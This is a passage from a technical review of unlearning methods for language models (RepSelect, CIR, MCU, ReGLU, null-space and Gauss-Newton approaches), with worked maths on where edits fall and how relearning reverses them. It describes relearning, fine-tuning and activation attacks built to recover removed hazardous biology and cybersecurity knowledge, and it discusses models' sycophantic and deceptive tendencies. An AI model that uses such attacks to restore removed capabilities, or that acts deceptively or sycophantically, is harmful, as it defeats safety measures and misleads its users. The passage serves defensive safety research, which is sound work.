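Both groups also tried other ways of recovering the knowledge. Sondej and colleagues put examples in the prompt, stored the weights at lower precision, fine-tuned on harmless text, and designed attacks specifically against RepSelect. On the biology facts, none of the attacks on the weights recovered more than ordinary relearning did, and example prompts left the RepSelect model's score close to zero. Xiao and colleagues tried an attack on internal activations, which brought accuracy on the cybersecurity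 questions to 35.8% with CIR alone and 28.7% with MCU added.

### Where the edits and the relearning fall

Both groups explain these results in the same way. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions that many texts share, and fine-tuning on related text mostly changes those directions back. This makes a prediction about where the weight changes lie, which Sondej and colleagues checked in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the principal components of the forget set's activations and computed the share of each weight change ΔW that falls along the first 50:

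‖ΔW V₅₀‖² / ‖ΔW V‖²

Here the columns of V₅₀ are the first 50 components, the columns of V are all 400 components analysed, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. An update spread evenly over the 400 components would have a share of 12.5%. The share was 33% to 41% for four baselines, 34% for fine-tuning on the forget data, and about 6% for RepSelect.

The measure covers only the 400 components, so RepSelect's 6% is a share of only part of its edit. The overlap also varies between models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the baselines and the fine-tuning had shares of 50% to 62%, compared with 4% for RepSelect. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning had a share of 17% to 27%, depending on the layer, and the lower figure is not far above what an even spread would give.

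Xiao and colleagues looked at activations instead of weights. For each component, they computed how much of the change from unlearning relearning had undone. If an activation's component along v is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery is 7/8, or 87.5%. They found that unlearning changed the top components most, and these often recovered by more than 90%, much more than the minor components did.

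CIR's changes to the activations are also concentrated in the top components, yet CIR resists relearning far better than the unfiltered methods. The simple explanation does not easily account for this, so Xiao and colleagues explain CIR's resistance through the weights. In their approximation, relearning quickly reverses a weight change that connects an input direction with large activations to an output direction with large gradients. CIR removes both kinds of direction from its update, so relearning reverses the remaining changes slowly.

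### Two theorems about relearning

Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for the share of a change that relearning undoes along one component:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant that depends on the step size and the model. The exponential arises because each step removes a fraction cσ² of the remaining change.

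If two components have variances of 4 and 0.04 and c is 0.01, 100 steps of relearning undo 1 − e⁻⁴ = 98% of the change along the first and 1 − e^(−0.04) = 4% of the change along the second. Undoing 98% along the second would take 10,000 steps. According to a companion theorem, the squared change made by ordinary unlearning is proportional to σ², so 99% of it lies along the first component in this example. About 1% of that squared change remains after the 100 steps, compared with 92% for an edit confined to the second component.

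The derivation treats the activations as a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only while the weights stay close to their starting point. It also assumes that weight changes move activations about equally easily in every direction, and that the relearning data have the same top components as the forget set. According to the formula, everything unlearned eventually comes back. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that it might not, because gradients along minor components differ from one example to the next and so tend to cancel out when training averages over a batch.

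The proposition in RepSelect concerns overlap instead of speed. Suppose the unlearning update has no component along the top k directions of the forget gradient G, and the relearning update is a multiple of G. Then the share of the relearning update that falls in the part of the space where the unlearning took place is

ε = (σ²ₖ₊₁ + … + σ²_d) / (σ²₁ + … + σ²_d)

where the σᵢ are now the singular values of G, and d is their number. The result follows because removing the top k directions from G deletes exactly the first k terms of its decomposition. With singular values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and k = 2, the overlap is (4 + 1)/85, or about 6%.

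Both assumptions are strong. Soft collapse leaves the kth direction at full strength, so the real update has components inside the top k. The proposition strictly describes only a version with full removal. The forget gradient also comes from the model before unlearning, but relearning starts from the unlearned model, which makes different errors and will have different gradients.

One of the stress tests also suggests that overlap is only part of the explanation. Some attacks designed against RepSelect concentrated fine-tuning on low-variance directions, where most of RepSelect's edit should lie. These attacks recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, although they should have recovered more if the edit survived only because relearning normally works in other directions. Gradient cancellation would explain this better, since the details of one fact give the model little help with the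 details of another.

### Removing other directions instead

Measurements of overlap cannot show that the choice of directions causes the robustness. Xiao and colleagues tested this by changing which directions MCU removes while keeping their number the same, at 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. One version removed the top components and the mean as usual, another removed the same number of components from just below the top, and a third removed random directions. All of them used MLP breaking with CIR. Accuracy after relearning was as follows:

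| Directions removed by MCU | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None (CIR alone) | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Middle components | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Top components and mean | 31.6% | 26.4% |

Removing random or middle directions gave nearly the same results as removing none, so the benefit does not come merely from shrinking the space in which the loss acts. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but the effect is small. The held-out fifth of the biology set has only about 29 questions, so a gap of three points is about one question.

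The test also changes two things at once, because only the top-component version removes the mean. Leaving the mean in place had made almost no difference on cybersecurity but had undone the benefit on biology, so the evidence for removing the top components comes mainly from the cybersecurity result.

In a related test that does not involve the mean, Sondej and colleagues restricted the unlearning update to one band of components of the forget gradient at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally produced more unlearning, and relearning reversed less of it.

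However, low variance in the forget set does not always identify what is specific to the unwanted knowledge. On RWKU with Qwen3.5-9B, the squared form of soft collapse left an answer probability of 37.5% after relearning when the directions came from the forget set, but 23.8% when they came from the retain set. On the WMDP facts, the retain-set version was never more than 0.8 points worse. The composition of the forget sets may explain the difference. The RWKU set has 801 passages about ten people, so a feature that identifies one person may be active in about a tenth of the text. By the formula p(1 − p)s², the variance of such a feature is 0.09s², compared with about 0.005s² for a feature tied to one of the 189 biology facts. Some of what the model should forget about each person could therefore be among the top components, which the filter protects.

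## Why principal components mislead when the harmful feature is common

The features behind a tendency such as flattery could be far more common among forget texts than those that identify one person in RWKU. If every text in a forget set flatters the user, the features the model uses to flatter may be active in all of them. CIR treats features that are common among the forget texts as irrelevant, so it would exclude these features from the weight update, leaving the flattery in the model.

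Sondej and Yang acknowledge this limitation. They expect the harmful features behind tendencies such as power-seeking to be "often quite common across training texts", and conclude that choosing what to collapse will take more than PCA in those cases. They leave the problem to future work. They tested CIR only on hazardous facts, and Xiao and colleagues tested MCU only on knowledge, so RepSelect is the only one of the three filters with results on tendencies.

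### A fact, a tendency and some grammar

A small model shows how PCA goes wrong. Suppose each activation is a sum of independent features, and each feature has its own direction at right angles to the others. A feature of strength s that is present in a share p of the tokens has variance p(1 − p)s², as before. Here are three such features:

| Feature | Share of tokens p | Strength s | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
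| One hazardous fact | 0.002 | 10 | 0.2 |
| A harmful tendency | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless grammar | 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 |

PCA ranks the grammar first, with 60% of the total variance, the tendency second, with 38%, and the fact last, with 2%. Yet the fact is the strongest of the three wherever it occurs.

Removing the first two components from the update leaves only the fact. This works if we want the model to forget the fact, but if we want it to unlearn the tendency, the same step protects the tendency and makes the update act on a fact that happened to appear in a few of the texts. Removing only the first component would let us unlearn the tendency, but we couldn't tell from the variances that we should stop there. If the tendency had a strength of 5.5 instead of 4, its variance would be 7.6 and it would itself be the first component. Erasing the top components from the activations wouldn't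 work either, because it would remove the grammar along with the tendency.

This can also happen when the tendency is present in far fewer or far more than half of the tokens. At a strength of 4, its variance is lower than the fact's only if it is present in fewer than 1.3% of tokens or more than 98.7%.

A tendency may also be several features. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports an experiment on sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Removing the directions for one behaviour made it undetectable in the later layers, while the others remained detectable. But splitting a tendency into narrower features does not make them rare. If our tendency consists of three features of strength 4, each present in a sixth of the tokens, then the variance of each feature is 2.2, still 11 times that of the fact.

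Different forms of a tendency may also share a feature. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy by subtracting a model's baseline activations from its sycophantic ones. The three modes share a dominant direction and differ in lower-variance components. If a forget set has the same structure, a PCA-based filter would protect the shared direction from the update while letting the update change the components that distinguish the modes.

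We could leave the common features in the update, but harmless text contains many of them too. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) studied this problem in image classifiers and logistic regression. Most runs that raised the loss on the forget set either left the classifier almost unchanged or broke it, even when they also trained on the retain set.

Their formula for logistic regression shows how far such an update can overshoot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 retain examples and all 50 forget examples have some feature. With a penalty strength of 10 on large weights, the feature's weight is 0.014 in the original model and 0.010 in a model retrained without the forget examples. Raising the average forget loss while lowering the average retain loss takes the weight to −0.099, which reverses the feature's effect, whereas retraining would have kept it nearly the same.

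### When every token has the feature

As a feature becomes nearly universal, its variance falls again and it moves into the mean. A feature contributes ps to the mean along its direction. For the tendency, with a strength of 4, the numbers are:

| Share of tokens p | Variance | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 3.96 |
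| 1 | 0 | 4 |

At p = 1, the tendency is absent from the principal components, so removing only those components would leave it intact, which is the right outcome. But CIR and MCU also remove the direction of the mean, which now contains the tendency.

Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the tendency and the second represents the grammar. Half of the tokens have activation (4, 5) and the other half have (4, 0), so the mean is (4, 2.5). Removing the mean's direction turns the two activations into (−1.12, 1.80) and (1.12, −1.80). The tendency, which was 4 in every token, is now slightly negative in half of them and slightly positive in the rest.

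These values average to zero, as they do in general, because subtracting each vector's component along the mean direction reduces the mean to zero. The update changes the layer's response to a direction v by Σₜ gₜ(a′ₜ·v). If the output gradients gₜ are the same for all tokens, this sum is zero, and the update doesn't change the response to the tendency. When the gradients differ, some change remains, but its sign depends on which tokens have the larger gradients.

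RepSelect does not centre the data, so a feature's rank depends on its average squared strength, ps², which keeps rising as p approaches 1. In this example it is 16 for the tendency and 12.5 for the grammar. If the output gradients are similar across tokens, the tendency would therefore still rank near the top, and RepSelect would remove most of its contribution to the update.

Low variance can therefore mean that a feature is rare or that it is almost always present. A feature present in 1% of tokens has the same variance as an equally strong one present in 99%. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) relies on the second case, in models that process both images and text. One of its tests makes a model forget half of the men with right-wing political views that it knows about. The paper argues that PCA on such a forget set should put differences between individuals in the high-variance components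 and information about the group in the low-variance ones, because nearly every forget example shares that information. A method that searched the low-variance components for facts about individuals would also find information about the group.

Adding harmless text before running PCA does not solve the problem. If every token in the forget set has the tendency and we mix in an equal amount of text without it, p falls from 1 to 0.5. The tendency moves from the mean to the components, where its variance is the largest possible for its strength. The filter protects it in either place. Sondej and Yang note that one can compute the components for CIR from any data, but they got their best results, which were for facts, from the forget set alone.

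### Missing labels and overlapping features

PCA receives only unlabeled vectors. If the tendency and the grammar in our example swapped meanings, so that the stronger feature was the harmful one, the vectors and their principal components would stay the same. Variance reflects how much a feature contributes to the activations, regardless of how much harm it does.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method that controls sycophancy using principal components. It examines the top ten with the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it makes more likely. At one end, the components favoured analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale". At the other end, they favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", and rare fragments of computer code with no clear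 connection to sycophancy. The paper concludes that the components contain noise as well as the sycophancy signal. The logit lens is only a rough guide to what a direction does, but the code fragments suggest that even components computed for a particular tendency are not specific to it.

PCA also requires its components to be at right angles to one another, and a model's features need not be. Keep the variances at 6.25 for the grammar and 4 for the tendency, but let the grammar lie along (1, 0) and the tendency along (0.6, 0.8). The covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, is then

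6.25 (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + 4 (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8)

and its first principal component is about (0.95, 0.32), a direction between the two features. Removing it takes out 90% of the grammar's squared length and 68% of the tendency's. The second component, about (−0.32, 0.95), is a mixture as well. No choice between these two components separates the tendency from the grammar, even if we know which feature is harmful. The same mixing occurs between features at right angles if they tend to appear together, as flattery and exclamation marks might.

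### What RepSelect's top components contain

Sondej and colleagues examined the components of real forget sets and interpret the results as evidence that the top components contain what the forget and retain sets have in common. They computed the components from the biology forget set at one middle layer, grouped them by rank, and measured the share of each set's variance along each group. The shares below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row is 100% minus the total for the listed groups.

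| Components | Forget variance | Retain variance | Ratio | Ratio on Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The retain set varies most along the top components. Each of the first ten has 0.45% of the retain variance on average, more than twelve times the 0.036% for each of the last hundred listed. But the forget variance falls even faster, by a factor of 38, so relative to the retain set, the top components are the most specific to the forget set and those outside the top 400 are the least specific.

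This pattern is partly automatic, because PCA picks the directions along which the forget set varies most. Its top components therefore tend to favour that set even when the two sets contain much the same features. The ratios alone do not show that the top components carry the hazardous content, but they also do not support the claim that the low-variance components are specific to the forget set.

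In a second measurement with similar results, Sondej and colleagues subtracted the mean retain activation from the mean forget activation and compared the resulting vector with the components. They report that the ten highest-variance components aligned with it 20 to 67 times as closely as the ten lowest did, though their detailed results range from 22 to 75 times. Forget texts also had larger values than retain texts along the top components and smaller values along the bottom ones. They conclude that RepSelect "suppresses directions that broadly distinguish forget from retain data", which is hard to reconcile with the view that it suppresses what the two sets share.

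Much of this difference probably comes from topic and style, since only the retain set consists of ordinary web pages. How much the sets share components also depends on the layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the top ten components of the biology forget set explained 18.6% of its variance and 18.5% of the retain set's variance. In a middle layer, they explained 27.7% and 14.7%.

For biology, the top components were associated with general terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or with very common words such as "the". For cybersecurity, the first component in one later layer was associated with "exploit", "payloads" and "malicious", and another top component was associated with "attacker". Protecting these cybersecurity directions makes sense when the aim is to forget particular software vulnerabilities, since people who defend networks need the same concepts. But if the problem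 is that a model is too willing to help attackers, these directions might be among the ones to change.

Sondej and colleagues made all of these measurements on hazardous knowledge. They did not measure where the features for cruelty or sycophancy lie in the tendency datasets, so we can only infer the common-feature problem in those datasets from the variance formula and from how well unlearning works.

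### Forget-specific or cheap to edit

If the low-variance directions are not especially specific to the forget set, concentrating the update there may work because it does less damage to the layer's output on harmless text. An edit of a given size changes that output in proportion to how much the text varies along the edited direction, so the change is smaller where the retain variance is low.

We can use the shares for Llama-3.1-8B to roughly estimate the effect of an ordinary gradient step, which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Suppose the squared size of the forget gradient along each component is proportional to the forget variance there. Among the 400 listed components, the first ten would then provide 30% of the forgetting and cause 69% of the damage, measured as the squared change in output on the retain set. Shrinking the update along those ten would therefore reduce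 the damage by a larger fraction than the forgetting.

There are also many more low-variance directions, and this matters because damage grows with the square of an edit's size while forgetting grows only in proportion to it. Spreading an edit over more directions is therefore more efficient. For a fixed amount of damage, the most forgetting that n similar directions can provide is proportional to

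√(n × forget variance / retain variance)

For the first ten components this is √(10 × 4.3) = 6.6, and for components 301 to 400 it is √(100 × 1.4) = 11.8. The hundred low-variance directions together allow almost twice as much forgetting as the top ten, even though each is less specific to the forget set.

This first-order calculation treats the components separately, so the exact numbers mean little. But it suggests that RepSelect can succeed even if the low-variance directions are not forget-specific. For their newer variant, Sondej and colleagues make the related argument that the most efficient update divides each direction by its variance on the retain set.

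When the target is a tendency such as cruelty, edits along low-variance directions could make the recorded cruel answers less likely by changing how the model handles particular animals or methods, while leaving its general tendency to be cruel mostly unchanged. Performance on new examples is therefore a better guide than variance for choosing which directions to remove.

### RepSelect on animal abuse and sycophancy

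Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on two tendencies, animal abuse and sycophancy. For animal abuse, they used 371 harmful exchanges from BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled language-model answers. They chose this category because cruelty to animals takes no special knowledge, so unlearning it would not also test the removal of a skill. For sycophancy, they used 250 prompts with answers that flatter users and endorse their opinions. For both tendencies, they measured the per-token probability of harmful answers held out from training.

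RepSelect still outperformed the baselines after relearning for both tendencies on all three models. This is the best evidence against the common-feature objection, since a filter that fully protected the tendency should not have worked at all. But the advantage was smaller for tendencies than for facts. In an earlier set of experiments with four models, the ratio ranged from 4 to 15 for animal abuse and from 8 to 50 for biology.

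The absolute reductions were smaller too. The scores below are from before relearning, in the models that Sondej and colleagues used to test an attack designed against RepSelect. The settings differed slightly from those used for the earlier biology results.

| | Biology, Llama | Animal abuse, Llama | Biology, Qwen | Animal abuse, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 12.8% |
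| NPO | 13.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| RMU | 15.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| RepSelect | 1.7% | 12.8% | 2.3% | 9.0% |

On Llama, RepSelect lowered the score by 89% for biology but by only 18% for animal abuse. On Qwen, the reductions were 66% and 30%. For animal abuse, at least one baseline unlearned more than RepSelect on each model, and on Qwen RMU unlearned much more. RepSelect did better only after ordinary relearning, which almost completely reversed the baselines' unlearning. Its main advantage for biology was that it could unlearn much more within the damage limit, while its main advantage for animal abuse was that the unlearning lasted.

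Reducing the probability of each token by 18% still makes a 50-token answer about 20,000 times less likely. But a drop in the probability of particular answers is weaker evidence that a model has lost a tendency than that it has lost a fact. There are few ways to state the correct answer to a biology question, but there are countless cruel answers, and a model that has become less likely to produce one of them may produce another.

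RepSelect did better against harmful examples in the prompt. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method separately for this test. With five harmful exchanges before the request, the original Llama model scored 20.0% on animal abuse, compared with 1.3% after RepSelect. Gradient Difference, the best baseline, reached 2.0%, so RepSelect's advantage in this test was small.

Another result suggests that RepSelect's update still contains some of what the harmful answers share. Sondej and colleagues varied the number of animal abuse examples in the forget set and measured the effect on the same held-out answers. Ten examples gave more than half of the greatest reduction, and 90 gave all of it. Details that differ from one example to the next could hardly transfer so well to held-out answers from only ten examples.

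Soft collapse may explain how this is possible, because it shrinks the top directions without removing them. After RepSelect has collapsed both sides, a direction whose singular value is ten times the smallest of the 512 keeps a hundredth of its original size, much less than in an ordinary update. Some of the tendency may also lie outside the top directions. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that removing the principal directions for sycophancy changed the model's sycophantic behaviour by less than 7%, so much of the behaviour does not depend on them. An update that avoids such directions could still weaken the rest of the behaviour, while the part that depends on them persists to some extent. This would fit the modest reductions, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

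Choosing the protected directions by their variance in the forget set seems to have a drawback. With the squared form of soft collapse, taking them from the retain set instead gave better results for both tendencies on all three models, but not for the hazardous facts.

### Updates restricted to bands of components

The most direct evidence about where the useful part of an update lies comes from a test in which Sondej and colleagues kept only the components in one range of ranks at a time, on both the activation and gradient sides. The last range contained every component beyond the top 1,024.

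The lower-variance bands generally did better, which agrees with the rough calculation for biology. However, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the last band has 3,072 directions, three times as many as all the others together, so some of its advantage may come from spreading the edit over more directions.

Animal abuse on Qwen3.5-9B was the exception. Unlearning in the higher-variance bands seemed stronger at first, as one would expect if the tendency is a common feature with high variance, but relearning then reversed more of it than in the lower bands. Sondej and colleagues take this as a reason to evaluate unlearning only after relearning. The result also suggests that variance is more useful for predicting how long an edit will last than for locating a tendency.

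The argument by Xiao and colleagues about gradients cancelling out in a batch also gives a reason why common features should be easy to relearn. They write ρ for the share of a component's variance that examples from the same context have in common. When relearning averages gradients over a batch of B examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise along that component is about

√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

With batches of 16, the ratio is 12 for a component with ρ = 0.9 and 0.4 for one with ρ = 0.01. Every example of a tendency contains it, so fine-tuning on a few examples gives a consistent signal for restoring it. If this applies to tendencies, letting the update change the harmful direction would make unlearning more relevant but not necessarily more durable.

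Work on deception has run into the same difficulty without using principal components. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats deception as a behaviour that occurs in certain contexts, such as under pressure, rather than as knowledge. The method trains the model to recognise the pressure and not act on it, and uses a retain set of harmless behaviour in similar contexts. Deception fell to a few percent, and the model could still keep a secret when asked. But the removal was shallow, and making it more resistant made the model worse at using information from its context.

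## Choosing directions by comparing forget and retain variance

A retain set of harmless behaviour in similar contexts can also help with choosing which directions to remove. Variance on the forget set alone cannot distinguish a harmful tendency from ordinary grammar, because both are common there. In the retain set, grammar should still be common but the tendency should be rare, so comparing each direction's variance on the two sets should separate the tendency from the grammar.

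### The difference and the ratio

Let F be the covariance matrix of the forget activations and R that of the retain activations. The variance along a direction v is then vᵀFv on the forget set and vᵀRv on the retain set. The difference criterion looks for directions where the first is large and a multiple of the second is small:

vᵀFv − α vᵀRv = vᵀ(F − αR)v

The best directions are the eigenvectors of F − αR with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. PCA takes the top eigenvectors of F, so it is the special case α = 0. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) uses this criterion to find patterns in one dataset that a background dataset lacks.

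The ratio criterion divides instead of subtracting:

vᵀFv / vᵀRv

The directions with the highest ratio of forget variance to retain variance are the solutions v of Fv = λRv with the largest λ. These solutions are called generalised eigenvectors, and λ is the ratio for each direction.

The two criteria can disagree. Suppose the forget variances along two axes are 9 and 1, and the retain variances are 8 and 0.1:

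| | First axis | Second axis | Axis chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (forget variance) | 9 | 1 | First |
| Difference, α = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | First |
| Difference, α = 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.89 | Second |
| Ratio | 1.125 | 10 | Second |

Harmless text varies almost as much along the first axis as the forget set does, so editing that axis would do a lot of damage. Ranking axes by the unweighted difference in variance can still select it, because when both variances are large, even a small relative difference between them can be large in absolute terms.

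The choice changes once α passes 1.01, and the data don't determine which α is right. *DPCA* (2017) notes that there is no rule of thumb for setting it. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) found that results are sensitive to this weight, and that weighting the background more heavily than the target often works better than weighting them equally. This sensitivity matters less when exploring data, where one can learn from several values of α, than in unlearning, where one has to choose a single value.

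The criteria also differ when features are not at right angles. In the earlier example, the grammar lies along (1, 0) and the tendency along (0.6, 0.8), and no principal component separated them. If the retain set contains the same grammar but not the tendency, then F − R contains only the tendency, and the unweighted difference is largest exactly along (0.6, 0.8). The ratio is largest along (0, 1), which contains part of the tendency and none of the grammar. The difference is therefore better for locating the tendency, but the ratio is better for filtering an update, because an update that responds only to (0, 1) leaves the layer's response to the grammar unchanged.

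### Directions that harmless text hardly uses

The ratio is unreliable when the retain variance is close to zero. In the example, a third axis with a forget variance of 0.002 and a retain variance of 0.0001 would have a ratio of 20, twice that of the second axis, although the forget set varies little along it. Small samples make this worse. A thousand retain activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions leave at least 3,096 directions with a measured variance of exactly zero, where the ratio is undefined.

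The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to every retain variance, which has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance ε to each entry of the retain activations. With ε = 0.01, the ratios for the three axes are 1.1, 9.1 and 0.2, so the second axis again ranks first. If ε is too large, the retain variances have little effect and the ranking returns to that of PCA. In this example, any value between 0.0001 and 0.89 selects the second axis.

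The difference criterion has a similar problem when α is large. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) notes that the method then minimises background variance instead of maximising target variance. Here, the criterion switches to the third axis once α exceeds 10.

### Starting an adapter from the difference

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, use the difference criterion to decide where a LoRA adapter should begin. Their method, ReGLU, looks for a weight change ΔW that alters a layer's outputs a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set. With x as the layer's input, it maximises

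(1 − β) E_forget‖ΔWx‖² − β E_retain‖ΔWx‖²

where E is an average over the named set. Since enlarging ΔW could raise this without limit, ReGLU considers changes of one form, in which the adapter outputs the part of the layer's original output h that lies along r chosen directions. The expression is then the sum of the weighted differences along those directions, so the top r eigenvectors of the difference matrix maximise it. Dividing by 1 − β shows that β plays the role of α, with α = β/(1 − β). In the two-axis example, β = 0.5 selects the first axis and β = 0.51 the second.

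ReGLU averages h ⊗ h without subtracting the mean. This matters for tendencies because a feature with the same strength in every forget token has no variance but still counts fully in this average.

The matrices come from a small number of examples. Xiao, Mo and colleagues give a bound in which the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The chosen directions are stable only if the last eigenvalue kept is well above the first one left out. The scores of 1 and 0.9 in the table are close enough that a little noise can reverse their order.

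The second part of ReGLU is a penalty during training. If the columns of P are the top k principal directions of the retain outputs, and B is the adapter matrix that writes to the layer's output, the penalty is

‖BᵀP‖²

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero when the adapter writes nothing along those k directions. With k = 1 in our example, it would push the adapter off the first axis whatever the value of β, which makes the method less dependent on that setting.

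Xiao, Mo and colleagues tested ReGLU on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about made-up authors and then must forget some of them. The score compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors, on a log scale where values closer to zero are better. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the authors, ReGLU scored −1.1 with one forget loss, compared with −7.5 for the best method that selects individual weights by importance. With another forget loss, the gain was much smaller. ReGLU scored −13.3, and the better of the two weight-selection methods scored −14.7. Sondej and colleagues avoid TOFU because newly inserted knowledge may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pretraining.

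### Confining the edit to unused directions

Null-space methods ignore the forget variance and use only directions in which harmless data has almost no variance. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the part of a multimodal model that processes images. The method computes the covariance of the retain activations and uses the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as an adapter's fixed input matrix. Training changes only the adapter's output matrix. The input matrix maps harmless inputs to almost zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing for them, regardless of how the output matrix is trained.

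The method protects the retain set well by construction, but the directions it chooses may have little variance in the forget data too. In the three-axis example, it would choose the third axis first. The forget activations are about 22 times smaller along that axis than along the second, so the weights would need to change about 22 times as much for the same effect.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, apply a similar constraint to weight updates instead of activations. They compute the gradients of several retain examples and remove the part of the forget gradient that lies in their span. If the forget gradient is (3, 1) and the only retain gradient is (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 1). They prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged, to first order, if and only if it is orthogonal to every retain gradient. Orthogonality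 here is defined in a geometry that accounts for how the optimiser scales each weight. A-GEM, the continual-learning technique mentioned earlier, does the same with a single retain gradient.

The guarantee covers only the retain examples used and only small steps, since the remaining damage grows with the square of the step size. On TOFU the projection helped most forget losses. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of how much text about the forgotten authors could be extracted fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the same measure for the retained authors rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Results on the WMDP cybersecurity questions were less clear:

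| Forget loss | WMDP-Cyber | With projection | MMLU | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 24.2% | 23.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| NPO | 34.6% | 36.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| WGA (weighted gradient ascent) | 24.6% | 38.2% | 25.5% | 55.0% |

The original model scored 44.5% on the cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Of the three losses in the table, only Gradient Difference did better on both scores with the projection. Outside the table, SimNPO and two other losses also did better on both, but by less than half a percentage point. With WGA, the projection repaired a badly damaged model but also brought back most of the hazardous knowledge, which means that much of the earlier forgetting had come from general damage.

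### Giving every direction a price

A projection blocks edits along some directions and leaves edits along the rest unrestricted. Another approach is to measure how much an edit along each direction damages harmless behaviour, then look for the edit that causes the most forgetting for a fixed amount of damage. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem this way for all the edited weights together. The single-layer version leads to the variant of RepSelect that Sondej and colleagues recommend.

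Let D be the matrix we subtract from the weights, and G the gradient of the flipped loss on the forget set, as before. To first order, the forgetting is ⟨G, D⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

For the damage, consider one retain token with activation a and output gradient g. Subtracting D changes the log-probability of the predicted token by an amount of size g·(Da). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the average square of this quantity, if the tokens come from the model's own predictions. Let R now be the average of a ⊗ a over retain tokens and S the average of g ⊗ g. If activations and gradients vary independently, the average square is

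⟨D, SDR⟩

At the best D, no small adjustment can increase forgetting without increasing damage. The derivatives of the two quantities must therefore be proportional, which means that G is a multiple of SDR. Solving for D gives

D ∝ S⁻¹ G R⁻¹

The best update is therefore the forget gradient with each component divided by the retain variance along its direction, once for the activations and once for the output gradients.

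To see what this does in the two-axis example, suppose the forget gradient has components 3 and 1, whose squares are the forget variances, and ignore the output-gradient side by setting S to the identity. Damage grows with the square of an update's size, so the last column divides the forgetting by the square root of the damage:

| Update | Components | Forgetting | Damage | Forgetting at a damage of 1 |
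|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 1 | 10 | 72.1 | 1.18 |
| First axis only | 3, 0 | 9 | 72 | 1.06 |
| Second axis only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.16 |
| Divided by retain variance | 0.375, 10 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 3.34 |

The best update produces almost three times as much forgetting as the ordinary one for the same damage. The square of its final score is 11.125, the sum of the two directions' ratios, 1.125 and 10. So each direction's ratio measures how much it contributes to efficient forgetting.

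However, the formula weights all directions instead of keeping only the few with the highest ratios. In the earlier measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten principal components of the biology forget set had the highest ratio, at 4.3, while those outside the top 400 averaged 0.5. A method that kept only the ten highest ratios might well choose components that RepSelect shrinks most. But about 3,700 components are outside the top 400, so if the squared forget gradient is proportional to the forget variance, the sum of ratios assigns those components roughly 70% of the forgetting and the top ten less than 2%.

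### Gauss-Newton steps

For all the weights θ together, the retain divergence after a small change δ is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is a curvature matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The best step is H⁻¹ times the forget gradient. H has as many rows as the model has weights, so it is too large to store. McKinney and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that activations and output gradients are independent. For each weight matrix, H then reduces to the two smaller matrices R and S, which are easy to invert. Their method, K-FADE, also adds a small constant to the curvature before inverting it, for the same reason that the ratio criterion needs ε.

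They estimate the curvature from the retain set alone. Including the forget set generally made the updates less specific, as expected from the formula, which would then penalize edits more along directions that the forget set uses.

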